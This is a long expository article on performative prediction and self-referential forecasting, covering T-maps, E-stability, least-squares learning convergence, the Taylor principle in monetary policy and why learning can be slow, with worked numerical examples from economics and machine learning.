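# Convergence and instability when AI predictors are trained on outcomes their own outputs shaped

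## How a forecast can change the outcome it predicts

People act on forecasts, and what they do can change the outcome. Suppose a video platform's model estimates how long each visitor would watch each video, and the platform puts the videos with the longest estimates at the top of the page. Visitors click on what they see first, so those videos collect more watch time than they would have lower down, and the forecast is at least partly self-fulfilling. Traffic forecasts can be self-defeating. If a navigation service reports that a route is clear, drivers switch to it and it jams. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of machine-learning research on such effects, uses recommendations and traffic as its first two examples.

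The companies that run such models periodically retrain them on new data, which the old model has already influenced. For example, this month's watch times depend on last month's ranking. Over many rounds of retraining, the forecasts may settle down and come true, swing back and forth, or drift further and further without settling. Even forecasts that settle down and come true can be bad for the people concerned. Macroeconomists have studied this loop since the 1980s, with households and firms as the forecasters, because prices and inflation depend on what people expect them to be. Machine-learning researchers began studying it in 2020 under the name performative prediction.

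### One line and its slope

A system is self-referential when the outcome depends on the forecasts people make of it. To analyse one, economists ask what would happen if everybody used a given forecast rule: what data would come out, and which rule would fit those data best? The function that takes the rule in use to the best-fitting rule is the T-map, written T. In the simplest case the rule is a single number θ, the forecast itself, and the map is a straight line:

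T(θ) = a + bθ

Here a is the average outcome when the forecast is zero, and b, the feedback slope, is how far the outcome moves when the forecast rises by one. QuantEcon's *Least Squares Learning in Self-Referential Models*, an online lecture in economic theory, works through a market of this kind with a = 1 and b = 0.6. If the numbers are minutes of watch time instead of prices, a forecast of 1 yields an outcome of 1.6, so it was too low, and a forecast of 4 yields 3.4, so it was too high. Only a forecast of 2.5 is self-confirming, since 1 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 2.5. In general, the self-confirming forecast is a/(1 − b). It is a fixed point of T, which economists call a rational expectations equilibrium, meaning that the data produced under the forecast rule confirm that rule.

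Feedback is positive when b is above zero, so that a higher forecast raises the outcome, and negative when b is below zero, so that a higher forecast lowers it. Traffic forecasts can produce negative feedback, because a forecast of heavy traffic keeps some drivers away. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, attributes the difference to two types of people, "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect others to use it are hermits, while depositors who join a bank run because they expect others to withdraw their money are trackers.

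Under positive feedback, a forecast can pull the outcome towards itself and still be wrong. With b = 0.6, for example, the forecast of 1 missed by 0.6. Every forecast would come true only if b were exactly 1 and a were zero.

What happens after a wrong forecast depends on how the forecaster revises it. Leaving out random noise, a simple revision rule is

new θ = θ + gain × (T(θ) − θ)

where the gain is the weight on the newest data. A gain of 1 means training on the last batch alone, and starting from 1 the forecasts run 1, 1.6, 1.96, 2.176, closing 40 percent of the remaining distance to 2.5 each time. A constant gain of one half forgets old data more slowly and gives 1, 1.3, 1.54, 1.732. A forecaster who weights all past observations equally has a gain of 1/t after t observations, so each revision counts for less than the one before.

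Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, writes the platform's problem in this form. A video's average watch time equals a stable signal plus a feedback coefficient times the watch time the model predicted. The stable signal, here *a*, is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the deployed model, and it might stand for the video's quality. In the example, the forecast that proves right is two and a half times the stable signal.

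### Existence, arrival and worth

Three separate questions are easily confused: whether a self-confirming forecast exists, whether learning reaches it, and whether it is a good forecast to reach. They are distinct even when the outcome is a straight-line function of the forecast.

If a stays at 1 and b is 1, the outcome is always one above the forecast, so no forecast can be self-confirming. If b is 1.5, a forecast of −2 is self-confirming. But a forecaster who starts at −1.9 sees an outcome of −1.85, raises the forecast to match, then sees −1.775, and keeps moving away from −2. Forecasters who update this way reach −2 only if they start there.

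Suppose that the learning works perfectly and that two videos differ in how strongly viewers respond to the ranking, which Hardt's equations allow. Video A has a stable signal of 1 and a feedback slope of 0.6, so its self-confirming forecast is 2.5. Video B is better, with a stable signal of 1.5, but its feedback slope is only 0.2, so its self-confirming forecast is 1.875. The platform therefore ranks A above B, and the data match its forecasts every month.

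*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer end-stage cancer patients. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and it treats only the patients with slow-growing tumours, whom the model expects to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped, and they die sooner. Because the model had already predicted shorter survival for these patients, its ability to tell longer-lived from shorter-lived patients looks as good as before or better. In the paper's simulations, such cases did not require extreme treatment effects.

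The accuracy measure depends only on how the model ranks patients. Actual survival probabilities in the untreated group would have fallen below the forecast, and a careful hospital might notice. But retraining would not help. The new model would correctly predict even shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and the hospital would continue to withhold the treatment from them.

### From Morgenstern to performative prediction

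Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, denied in 1928 that a correct public forecast was possible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner summarise his thesis: a forecast published with authority causes economic activity that changes the outcome, which makes the forecast invalid. Morgenstern returned to the subject in a 1935 article on perfect foresight, which *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) translates in part. He argued that a person with perfect foresight would have to know how everyone's actions affect prices and how their own future behaviour will affect the behaviour of others.

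The sociologist Robert Merton was more worried about forecasts that do come true. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, tells of a solvent bank that fails because depositors hear that it is failing and queue up to withdraw their money. Predicting the return of Halley's comet does nothing to its orbit, whereas the rumour ruined the bank. Merton's main application was to race in America. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that Black workers broke strikes; shut out of union jobs, many had little choice but to take work as strikebreakers; and the unionists then pointed to the facts. Where unions did admit Black workers, Merton notes, the strikebreaking virtually disappeared. This is a self-confirming forecast in the sense of the T-map, and a clear case of one that nobody should want. The data could not refute the belief as long as people acted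 on it. (A footnote names the self-defeating counterpart, the "suicidal prophecy", and leaves it there.)

A formal reply to Morgenstern came in 1954, from Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, who studied prices, and from Herbert Simon, who studied the effect of polls on elections. Their argument needs only a square and a pencil. Put the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical, both running from 0 to 1, and draw the diagonal on which the two are equal. Any curve that runs from the left edge to the right without leaving the square, and without a break, must touch the diagonal somewhere. Where it touches, the forecast comes true. So a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome is bounded and responds continuously to the forecast. (The line with a = 1 and b = 1 escapes the theorem because it is unbounded.)

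A correct forecast may exist without anyone ever knowing it because, as Palacio-Vera points out, the forecaster can calculate it only by knowing the whole response curve, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980) also showed, in *On the predictability of economic events*, that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

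Continuity is also a strong assumption. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, observe that it fails whenever people act on a cut-off, such as when doctors treat every patient above a certain risk. Suppose that a patient's risk is 70 percent untreated and 20 percent treated, and that doctors treat anyone with a forecast above 50 percent. No forecast can then be correct, because any forecast above 50 percent leads to treatment, which lowers the risk to 20 percent, and any other forecast leaves the risk at 70 percent.

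Farina and Perdomo address this by randomising between models. They prove that there is always a mixture of models that passes the test, meaning that no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produces. In the example, a system could forecast slightly above 50 percent for four patients in ten and exactly 50 percent for the other six. The average risk is then 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 70 = 50 percent, about as forecast, but six patients in ten go without a treatment that would have helped them all.

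Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. Forecasters who randomise can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, even within many subgroups, and in many cases as easily as if the predictions had no influence. But Perdomo also constructs a case in which such predictions explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the worst error available. Morgenstern seems to have been too pessimistic about whether correct forecasts exist, and the 1954 reply left open how useful a correct forecast is.

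Economists meanwhile built the self-confirming forecast into their models. In *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, Muth (1961) proposed that people's expectations are "essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory". Muth's example is a market in which producers must decide how much to make before they know the price. If they expect a high price, they produce more, and the extra supply pushes the price down. The feedback is therefore negative, and b equals minus the slope of supply divided by the slope of demand. Under Muth's hypothesis, a public forecast would have no substantial effect unless it drew on inside information, because people on average already expect what the theory predicts.

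Rational expectations describes people who already forecast correctly and does not explain how they learned to. Evans and McGough (2020), in *Adaptive Learning in Macroeconomics*, add that it is not in general rational for one person to hold rational expectations unless everyone else does, since the right forecast depends on what the others forecast. During the 1980s Bray, Savin, Evans, Marcet, Sargent and others therefore replaced Muth's forecasters with people who run a regression on past data, act on the result, and run it again when new data arrive. These people treat the world as fixed while their own learning is changing it, and QuantEcon's lecture calls the procedure "irrational" in that sense. The procedure can still converge to rational expectations if a condition called E-stability holds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) expresses this condition, when people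 forecast a single number, as a feedback slope below 1.

Machine learning researchers were late to study this problem because they had long assumed that models do not affect the source of their data. "Performative Prediction" (Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) dropped that assumption. Its framework uses a distribution map, which assigns to each model the distribution of data that appears while the model is deployed. The closest analogue to a rational expectations equilibrium is a performatively stable model, which best fits the data its own deployment produces. Such a model need not be performatively optimal, which means having the lowest loss when every candidate model is evaluated on the data its own deployment would produce.

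Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list ways in which this problem differs in machine learning from the version economists studied in the 1950s. A machine-learning model may be unable to fit the data perfectly even if nobody reacts to it, so a stable model need not be an optimal one. The model can change both who appears in the data and what happens to them. The economists considered one public forecast of one aggregate, whereas a deployed model makes a separate prediction about each person, who may then respond to it.

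### Three loops and the evidence on them

Three kinds of AI system affect the data that they or later models are trained on. Forecasting systems do this most directly, when people act on a forecast such as a medical risk score, a credit score or a price forecast. Recommendation systems are a special case in which the platform itself acts on the forecast by deciding what to show. The third kind is generative models, whose text and images become training data for later models without anyone needing to believe or act on a forecast.

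The straight line also describes this last case. Suppose a share b of the training data comes from the previous model and the rest from people, and some feature of the human data averages m. Then T(θ) = (1 − b)m + bθ, and the fixed point is m for any b below 1. At b = 1, with no human data left, every value is a fixed point, so nothing pulls a model back after it drifts.

Evidence on forecasts that people act on comes from national economies, laboratory experiments and field studies. Evans and McGough report that models with learning forecasters account for recurring hyperinflations in South America, while the same models with rational forecasters do not, and that models with learning forecasters have also helped explain experimental results. In most of these experiments, paid volunteers, and recently AI models, forecast a market price that depends on their forecasts. The experimenter can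 set b in these markets, but nobody can set it in a national economy. Farina and Perdomo cite field studies of deployed predictors in medicine, education and online search, where outcomes jump because decisions depend on whether a prediction passes a cut-off.

Much of the work on recommendations is theory and simulation. Outsiders rarely see a platform's successive models, and it isn't possible to separate what viewers like from what the ranking showed them using a click log alone. Hardt shows that in the linear case, three successive models would be enough to recover the feedback slope, b. In the running example, the models forecast 1, 1.6 and 1.96, so b is the second change divided by the first, or 0.36 / 0.6 = 0.6. This method fails if tastes or responses shift between retrainings, which may well happen on a real platform.

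Researchers can run the entire loop themselves when studying models trained on model output. They train a model, generate data with it, train the next model on that data, and repeat. Some of the experiments and analyses that Hardt cites find model collapse, a loss of variety or accuracy over successive models, while others find that fresh or accumulated real data keep the loop stable. Researchers have far more control than in any field study, but they also choose the mixture of human and generated data, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

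## When forecasters who estimate by least squares converge

In the early 1980s the economist Margaret Bray took Muth's market, in which firms decide how much to make before they know the price, and filled it with firms that learn from past prices. If every firm expects a price of θ, the market produces

price = a + bθ + noise

where the noise averages zero and stands for accidents of supply and demand. The firms know neither a nor b, and they do not suspect that their own forecasts matter. They believe that the price is some constant plus noise. Economists call this belief the perceived law of motion, and they call the equation above the actual law of motion. When the firms perceive a constant of θ, the actual constant is a + bθ, so the T-map takes the perceived law to the actual one.

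Anyone who believes in a constant plus noise should estimate the constant by averaging past prices, and that is all least squares amounts to in this market. The firms need not store the old prices, because they can revise the average one observation at a time:

new θ = θ + (1/t) × (price − θ)

Substituting the actual law for the price gives

new θ = θ + (1/t) × (T(θ) − θ + noise)

This is the revision rule with a gain of 1/t, with the noise put back in.

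Bray and N. E. Savin then let the firms observe something that helps predict the price before they produce, such as the cost of fertiliser, and regress the price on it. θ is now a regression coefficient, so when the cost is x, the firms forecast a price of θx. The actual coefficient is a + bθ, where a is the effect that cost would have on the price if the firms expected it to have none. The firms also keep a running average of x², written R, and each period they add (1/t) × (x/R) × (price − θx) to θ. Observations with a large x move the estimate more because they reveal more about the coefficient. This procedure, called recursive least squares, gives the same estimate as rerunning the regression from scratch every period, and it converges under the same condition on b as Bray's simple average.

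### Why the noise averages out

Each revision of the average has a systematic part, (1/t) × (T(θ) − θ), and a random part, (1/t) × noise. Both shrink as t grows, but the systematic parts can still move the forecast any distance, because they all have the same sign while θ stays on one side of the fixed point, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The random parts have mixed signs and largely cancel. Their total variance is the variance of a single noise term multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65.

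QuantEcon simulates Bray's market with a = 1, b = 0.6 and shocks whose standard deviation is 1. Suppose the forecast is 2 after 1,000 observations, while the self-confirming forecast is 2.5. Over the next 9,000 observations, the systematic part moves the forecast to about 2.3, and the random part adds a standard deviation of about 0.03. Single runs of the simulation are erratic in the early periods, but the average over 80 runs shows the systematic part clearly.

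Lennart Ljung, a control engineer, published a general method for such problems in 1977. Imagine a clock that advances by 1/t at observation t, which is the link between real time and "notional time" that Evans and Honkapohja (1994), in *Learning, convergence, and stability with multiple rational expectations equilibria*, describe. Measured on this clock, the forecast moves at a rate of T(θ) − θ, plus noise that matters less and less. For large t its path therefore follows the differential equation

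dθ/dτ = T(θ) − θ

where τ is the reading on the clock. The clock itself keeps slowing down. After t observations it reads roughly log t, so each further unit of τ multiplies the size of the sample by about 2.7, which is one reason why convergence can be slow.

A fixed point is E-stable, short for expectationally stable, if this equation leads back to it from every nearby starting point. For the straight line, T(θ) − θ equals (1 − b) times the gap between the self-confirming forecast and θ, so the gap shrinks when b is below 1 and grows when b is above 1.

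Convergence requires no lower limit on b, even though strong negative feedback makes outcomes swing wildly. If a = 1 and b = −1.5, the self-confirming forecast is 0.4, with prices measured as deviations from some normal level. Firms that expect 1 see −0.5. Revising the forecast towards that outcome moves it in the right direction and overshoots 0.4 only if the step is too long, so shorter steps solve the problem. If b = 1.2 instead, the self-confirming forecast is −5. Firms that expect 1 see 2.2 and revise upwards, away from −5, however short the step.

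Firms can therefore learn to predict prices in Muth's market, where the feedback is negative. People can also learn to predict prices in a simple monetary model that Evans and McGough describe, where output rises when prices are higher than people expected and b lies between 0 and 1.

### The convergence theorem and its converse

Bray and Savin proved convergence for their own market from first principles. Marcet and Sargent (1989), in *Convergence of Least Squares Learning Mechanisms in Self-Referential Linear Stochastic Models*, used Ljung's method to prove a general theorem for a class of models, including ones in which people regress a variable on its own past values. They showed that least-squares estimates converge to the rational expectations equilibrium with probability one if the differential equation leads to that equilibrium from every point the estimates can reach, and if the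 estimates and the data stay bounded.

Some of the theorem's conditions are easy to meet. The T-map must be smooth, no forecasting variable may duplicate another, and the shocks must not have very heavy tails. The forecasters may give recent data extra weight, but the extra weight must fade as the sample grows. Marcet and Sargent also assume a single equilibrium, but only to simplify the exposition.

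The requirement that the data stay within bounds is harder to meet. If people forecast from things they cannot influence, such as the weather, the data stay within bounds on their own. But if they forecast a price from last period's price, a run of odd early data may lead them to believe that prices grow explosively. Acting on that belief may then make prices explode, and the differential equation would no longer describe how the forecasts evolve.

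Marcet and Sargent's remedy is a "projection facility". The modeller picks a set of acceptable estimates, and whenever a new estimate falls outside it, the forecasters go back to an acceptable one, such as the last they held. One can read this as people ignoring observations that clash badly with their prior beliefs. The set has an economic basis in one of the paper's examples, where firms forecast their industry's capital stock from its previous level. With a discount factor of 0.95, a firm that expected capital to grow by more than about 2.6% each period would have no best investment plan, so it makes sense to rule such estimates out. In other applications it looks more like a convenience for the proof, and Marcet and Sargent concede that it is the less natural of their two ways of securing the bounds. Evans and McGough note that economists can do without it if they accept a weaker conclusion,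 such as convergence with a probability close to one.

The facility can also prevent convergence. It works if the differential equation points inwards everywhere on the edge of the acceptable set, so that estimates near the edge tend to drift back. If the equation points outwards along part of the edge, the estimates may repeatedly cross there, be returned to the set, and never reach the equilibrium inside it.

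Conversely, least-squares estimates have zero probability of settling on a forecast that is not a fixed point, at least inside the acceptable set, because the systematic pushes there all have the same sign and their sum grows without limit. The estimates also have zero probability of converging to a fixed point where the differential equation is unstable. Without noise, when a = 1 and b = 1.5, a forecaster who started at exactly −2 stayed there. With noise, the first shock moves the forecast off −2 and the feedback pushes it further away. QuantEcon's runs with b = 1.4 show the estimates moving away from an equilibrium that exists and that a forecaster who knew a and b could easily calculate. The projection facility does not help, because Marcet and Sargent show that no acceptable set yields convergence to an unstable equilibrium, except the trivial set that contains only that equilibrium.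 The theorem does not cover borderline cases, such as b = 1.

Least squares fails when b exceeds 1 because the forecasters treat each error as evidence about a fixed world, which Marcet and Sargent call a "continually falsified assumption". To shrink the actual errors, a forecaster would have to allow for the effect of the forecast on the outcome, and Marcet and Sargent note in a footnote that the correct adjustment involves the derivative of T. On the straight line, the correction is a factor of 1 − b. When b is 1.2 this factor is negative, so a forecaster who knew about the feedback would lower the forecast when the price came in above it, and would arrive at −5. Least-squares forecasters raise the forecast instead, which would be right in a world without feedback.

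### Several parameters and several equilibria

Most forecast rules have more than one parameter, so a single slope cannot describe the feedback. Suppose that people forecast house prices in two neighbouring towns. In each town, the price rises by 0.5 when the forecast for that town rises by one, and by 0.8 when the forecast for the other town does. If both forecasts rise by one, both prices rise by 1.3, which pushes the forecasts up further. Someone who studied only one town would find a slope of 0.5 and wrongly expect convergence.

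Convergence depends on the eigenvalues of the derivative of T. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which the T-map multiplies a particular combination of changes in the parameters. For the two towns, the eigenvalue is 1.3 when the forecasts rise together and −0.3 when one rises while the other falls. An equilibrium is E-stable if every eigenvalue has a real part below 1, and a single eigenvalue with a real part above 1 rules out convergence.

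The condition refers to real parts because eigenvalues can be complex, in which case forecasts cycle around the equilibrium. Suppose that raising the first town's forecast by 1 raises the second town's price by 2, that raising the second town's forecast by 1 lowers the first town's price by 2, and that neither forecast affects its own town's price. The eigenvalues are then 2i and −2i, whose real parts are zero, so the equilibrium is E-stable. Forecasters who average all past prices converge, but if they use only the latest prices, their errors double every round.

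Forecasters who run regressions also update R, their estimate of how much the forecasting variables vary. Marcet and Sargent show that updating R does not affect stability close to the equilibrium, because it only adds eigenvalues equal to −1, which are always stable, to those that come from the T-map. Far from the equilibrium, the full system can behave differently, and checking it may take numerical work when the forecasting variables depend on the forecasts. E-stability guarantees stability only in some region around the equilibrium and does not determine how large that region is.

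Two of Marcet and Sargent's examples apply the calculation to richer models. In one, a stock's price equals its dividend plus a discounted forecast of next period's price, and each dividend carries over part of the last. People forecast the price from the previous dividend. The feedback slope b is the discount factor times the share of the dividend that carries over. QuantEcon uses 0.8 and 0.9, so b is 0.72 and the self-confirming coefficient is about 3.2. Both factors are below 1 in this model, so their product is too, and learning always converges. In the other example, the investment model, firms estimate two coefficients, one on past capital and one on an outside cost. With QuantEcon's parameter values, the eigenvalues of the derivative are about −0.28 and −0.36, well within the limit. The feedback is negative because more capital lowers prices and gives firms less reason to invest.

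Some systems have several equilibria, and E-stability can help to choose among them. In the square that Grunberg and Modigliani used to show that a correct forecast exists, a response curve that starts above the diagonal at the left edge and ends below it at the right must cross from above to below somewhere. Unless the slope at that crossing is exactly 1, it is less than 1, and the forecast there is E-stable. A single bounded forecast with a smooth response therefore nearly always has a correct version that people can learn. If the curve crosses three times, they can learn the two outer forecasts. The middle one, where the slope exceeds 1, separates the starting points that lead to one from those that lead to the other. This guarantee does not extend to several forecasts at once.

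Evans and Honkapohja found that learning can fail to narrow several equilibria to one, which economists had hoped it would usually do. In their model, today's outcome depends on expectations up to two periods ahead, and there can be three simple equilibria. In each, the outcome is a different multiple of its previous value, plus a constant and noise. For some parameter values only the middle equilibrium is E-stable, and for others both outer ones are. In some cases the only robustly learnable equilibrium is one where the outcome explodes, even though a non-explosive equilibrium also exists.

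### Three gains on the same map

Before the theorem, the economists Stephen DeCanio, in 1979, and George Evans, in 1985, studied a cruder process. They applied the T-map repeatedly, so that each forecast equals the outcome that the previous forecast produced. An equilibrium that this process reaches is called "iteratively E-stable". The process is the revision rule with a gain of 1, and it fits forecasters who look only at the latest outcome.

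Without noise, a revision with any gain γ multiplies the gap between the forecast and the fixed point by 1 − γ(1 − b).

With a gain of 1, the multiplier is b, so the forecasts converge only if b lies between −1 and 1. With a constant gain γ, the multiplier is the same at every revision, and the forecasts converge if γ(1 − b) lies between 0 and 2. With a gain of 1/t, the multiplier changes as the data accumulate. For b = −1.5, it is −1.5, −0.25, 0.17 and 0.38 at the first four revisions, and it keeps rising towards 1. The first revision overshoots as much as it would with a gain of 1, but later revisions are smaller and the gap shrinks to zero. The forecasts eventually converge for any b below 1.

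The table covers three gains for each of two maps, both with a = 1 and a starting forecast of 0. The self-confirming forecast is 0.4 when b is −1.5, and −5 when b is 1.2.

| Gain | Converges if | Forecasts with b = −1.5 | Forecasts with b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b is between −1 and 1 | 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625 | 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.368 |
| 1/t | b is below 1 | 1, 0.25, 0.375, 0.391 | 1, 1.6, 2.04, 2.392 |
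| 0.5 | b is between −3 and 1 | 0.5, 0.375, 0.406, 0.398 | 0.5, 1.05, 1.655, 2.321 |

With b = −1.5, forecasts made with a gain of 1 swing ever more widely around 0.4, while those of the other two groups converge to it. Forecasts with a constant gain converge on this map only if the gain is below 0.8, so a gain of 0.9 would also make them diverge.

With b = 1.2, the forecasts don't converge at any gain. Forecasters who use a gain of 1/t could easily think they are converging, because each revision is smaller than the last, but their forecasts grow without limit and are near 17 after a thousand observations.

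Marcet and Sargent point out that the differential equation is stable whenever repeated application of T converges, but can also be stable when the repetition diverges. Evans and Honkapohja prefer the differential equation because it is the version with a precise connection to statistical learning. They think the iterative version is useful for describing people who reason their way to an equilibrium before any data arrive. A firm that knows a and b might reason that if everyone expects 0, the price will be 1, that the others will see this and expect 1, that the price will then be −0.5, and so on. With b = −1.5, this reasoning never converges. The firm could solve for 0.4 directly, but the chain of reasoning gives it no grounds to think that the others also expect 0.4. If the firms instead forecast using the average of past prices, their forecasts would converge to 0.4.

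The use of a constant gain also predates the theory of learning. When people forecast a single average, it is the rule economists call adaptive expectations, as Evans (2019) points out in the workshop slides *Adaptive Learning in Macroeconomics*. Evans and McGough report that the gain is typically between 0.01 and 0.05 in macroeconomic models of quarterly data. At 0.05, negative feedback would prevent convergence only if b fell below −39, so in practice only the upper limit of 1 matters for such forecasters. When there is noise, forecasts made with a gain that falls as 1/t eventually settle, but those made with a constant gain keep reacting to the latest shocks, so they hover around the fixed point and sometimes escape from it for a while.

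The same comparison applies to AI models, since a company can retrain on the latest batch of data alone or on everything it has gathered.

### Monetary policy as a choice of T-map

A designer can sometimes change b. Evans and McGough, for example, use a sales tax in the cobweb market to study how learners react to a change of regime. A 50 percent tax leaves firms with half the price, so they respond half as strongly to the price they expect, and b halves. If b was −1.5, it becomes −0.75, and the market converges even if firms look only at the last price. The tax also raises the price it converges to, from 0.4 to about 0.57, because firms supply less.

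A central bank has similar power over a whole economy. The standard model for studying this, the New Keynesian model, has two main equations. Output rises with expected future output and falls when the real interest rate, meaning the nominal rate minus expected inflation, goes up. Inflation rises with output and with expected inflation. The bank sets the nominal rate, often by a formula known as a Taylor rule:

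interest rate = φπ × inflation + φy × output gap

The output gap is the difference between output and its normal level. Inflation and the interest rate enter the rule as deviations from their targets. The bank chooses the coefficients φπ and φy.

Mitra and Bullard (2002), in *Learning about monetary policy rules*, worked out which choices lead to an equilibrium that people can learn by least squares. For a rule that responds to current inflation and output, their condition is

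κ(φπ − 1) + (1 − δ)φy > 0

where κ is the effect of the output gap on inflation, and δ, slightly below 1, is the weight people give to the next period relative to the present one. The condition holds whenever φπ exceeds 1 and φy is not negative. This is the Taylor principle: when inflation rises by one point, the bank should raise its rate by more than one point.

The reason is the real interest rate. Suppose people start to expect inflation to be one percentage point higher. If the central bank raises the nominal rate by less than a point, the real rate falls, people spend more, and inflation rises, which leads them to expect still more. A rise of more than a point increases the real rate, so spending falls and inflation comes in below what people expected.

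The bank's choice of interest-rate rule changes the T-map. In an illustrative case with κ = 0.1 and δ = 0.99, output falls by one for each point added to the real interest rate, the bank ignores output, and people forecast two averages, inflation and the output gap. If the bank holds its rate fixed, the largest real part among the T-map's eigenvalues is 1.36, so learning fails. It is 1.21 with φπ = 0.5 and exactly 1 with φπ = 1. With φπ = 1.5 it drops to 0.91, and learning succeeds.

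A response to output can make up for a slightly weak response to inflation. Bhattarai, Lee and Park (2013) state the generalised Taylor principle, under which the interest rate must rise more than one-for-one with inflation in the long run. If inflation rises permanently by one point, the output gap in this model eventually rises by (1 − δ)/κ, and the bank's rate by φπ + φy(1 − δ)/κ. This sum exceeds 1 exactly when the condition above holds. With the illustrative numbers, a bank with φπ = 0.9 would meet the condition only if φy were above 1.

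After years of near-zero interest rates in the United States, some economists, known as neo-Fisherians, proposed a policy that violates the principle. They wanted to raise inflation to its target by fixing the nominal rate at the higher level that goes with the target. They reasoned, correctly, that in a steady state the nominal rate equals the real rate plus inflation. Evans reports simulations he and McGough ran of the proposal, in which people learn from data. The central bank raises its inflation target from 1 to 3 percent and its fixed rate from 2 to 4 percent, and people immediately expect 2.8 percent inflation. Inflation then comes in slightly below the target. People lower their expectations, which raises the real interest rate and cuts spending, so inflation falls further and the economy enters a deepening recession. In a second run, people believe in the new target completely, but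 a single small drop in demand leads to the same decline. The equilibrium the neo-Fisherians describe exists in this model, but people who learn from data do not reach it.

Two policies can have the same equilibrium, but people may be able to learn it under only one of them. The self-confirming forecast is 2 both when a = 1 and b = 0.5 and when a = −0.4 and b = 1.2, but learners move away from it in the second case. Evans and McGough describe research that found the same thing in monetary policy, where some interest-rate rules are consistent with the best available equilibrium but make it unattainable.

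Economists had usually judged rules by another test, determinacy, which requires the model to have only one equilibrium that does not explode. When the bank responds to current data, the Taylor principle ensures both determinacy and learnability. But central banks see accurate figures only after a delay, and in practice they respond largely to forecasts. When the bank responds to last period's figures, some coefficients give a unique equilibrium that people cannot learn. When it responds to forecasts, a strong reaction to output can create many equilibria even though φπ exceeds 1. In some of these, people condition their forecasts on an irrelevant signal, which economists call a sunspot. Later research found that people can learn such equilibria. Mitra and Bullard's results for these rules support a firm response to inflation and a mild one to output.

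McCallum calls violations of the Taylor principle "genuinely undesirable" because none of the resulting rational expectations equilibria is learnable. Preston, in *Learning about monetary policy rules when long horizon expectations matter*, has households and firms forecast many periods ahead, rather than one as in Mitra and Bullard's model, and finds that the principle still ensures convergence. Galí (2026), in *Rethinking Monetary Policy Rules*, argues that the Taylor rule's focus on a short-term nominal rate can mislead, and that a rule for the long-term real rate may be more useful in models and in judging actual policy. A bank that followed such a rule would give the economy a different T-map, whose eigenvalues would have to be checked separately.

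## Why convergence can be slow, temporary or to a wrong forecast

The convergence theorem assumes that forecasters run least squares on the right variables, weight old and new data almost equally, have unlimited time, and live in an economy that never changes. Economists have dropped each of these assumptions to see which results still hold. Time is a good one to start with, because in the straight-line case the speed of learning depends only on b.

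### How long learning takes

Leave out the noise and suppose the gain is 1/t. Observation t then multiplies the gap between the forecast and the self-confirming forecast by 1 − (1 − b)/t, and the logarithm of that factor is roughly −(1 − b)/t. Adding up the logarithms gives −(1 − b) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t). The sum in brackets grows like log t, so for large t

gap ≈ constant × t^−(1 − b)

Forecasters need 10^(1/(1 − b)) times as much data to cut the gap to a tenth of its size. Without feedback (b = 0), that is ten times as much. At b = 0.6 it is about 316 times as much. At b = 0.95 it is 10^20 times as much, so a forecaster who starts with a hundred daily observations would need 10^22 days of data, which is about two billion times the age of the universe.

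Noise adds a second error. Without feedback, the error in an average shrinks like 1/√t, so four times the data halve it. Forecasters in a self-referential system get this rate only if b is below 1/2. *Slow Learning* (Christiano, Eichenbaum and Johannsen, 2026) credits this result to Benveniste, Métivier and Priouret. Each shock leaves a small mistake in the forecast that also fades like t^−(1 − b). When b exceeds 1/2, the early mistakes fade more slowly than 1/√t and come to dominate the error. When b is below 1/2, the error shrinks at the usual rate, but the textbook formula can still understate the standard error. At b = 0.4, the true value is about 2.2 times what the formula gives.

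*Slow Learning* (first released in 2024) extends the rate to models with many parameters, where b is the largest real part among the eigenvalues of the T-map's derivative. Christiano and colleagues calculate b for the models that central banks use. In a simple New Keynesian model, firms and unions can change prices and wages only occasionally, and people know everything about the economy except the average levels of consumption, inflation and the real wage. With ordinary parameter values, b is 0.84. Closing two thirds of the initial gap takes 881 quarters (more than 200 years) by the formula and 2,343 quarters (more than 500 years) in simulation.

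Sticky wages are the main cause. If unions expect inflation and know they may not get another chance to raise wages soon, they raise them now. This pushes up costs and prices, so the expectation partly fulfils itself. With flexible wages, b falls to 0.26, and people close the same share of the gap in five or six quarters.

Monetary policy matters about as much. In the sticky-wage model, the bank raises its rate 1.5 points in response to a one-point rise in inflation. If it raises the rate 2.5 points instead, b drops to 0.55 and the wait drops to between 12 and 24 quarters. If it raises the rate only 1.01 points, b is 0.97 and the wait exceeds a million quarters, even though the policy satisfies the Taylor principle and the equilibrium is E-stable. Halving the bank's response to output also speeds up learning, which is another reason for the mild response to output that Mitra and Bullard's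 results favoured.

These numbers come from a model without noise, and the simulated beliefs start out wrong in the direction that people correct most slowly, so the numbers are closer to a worst case than to an average one. But most other starting errors end up in that direction anyway, because their other components fade first. Christiano and colleagues quote the economist Xavier Vives's remark that "'slow' convergence may mean no convergence", and the effects of policy in their models support this. When interest rates are stuck at zero, government purchases raise output a lot under rational expectations, since everyone immediately expects more inflation. If people have to learn, a dollar of purchases raises output by only roughly a dollar.

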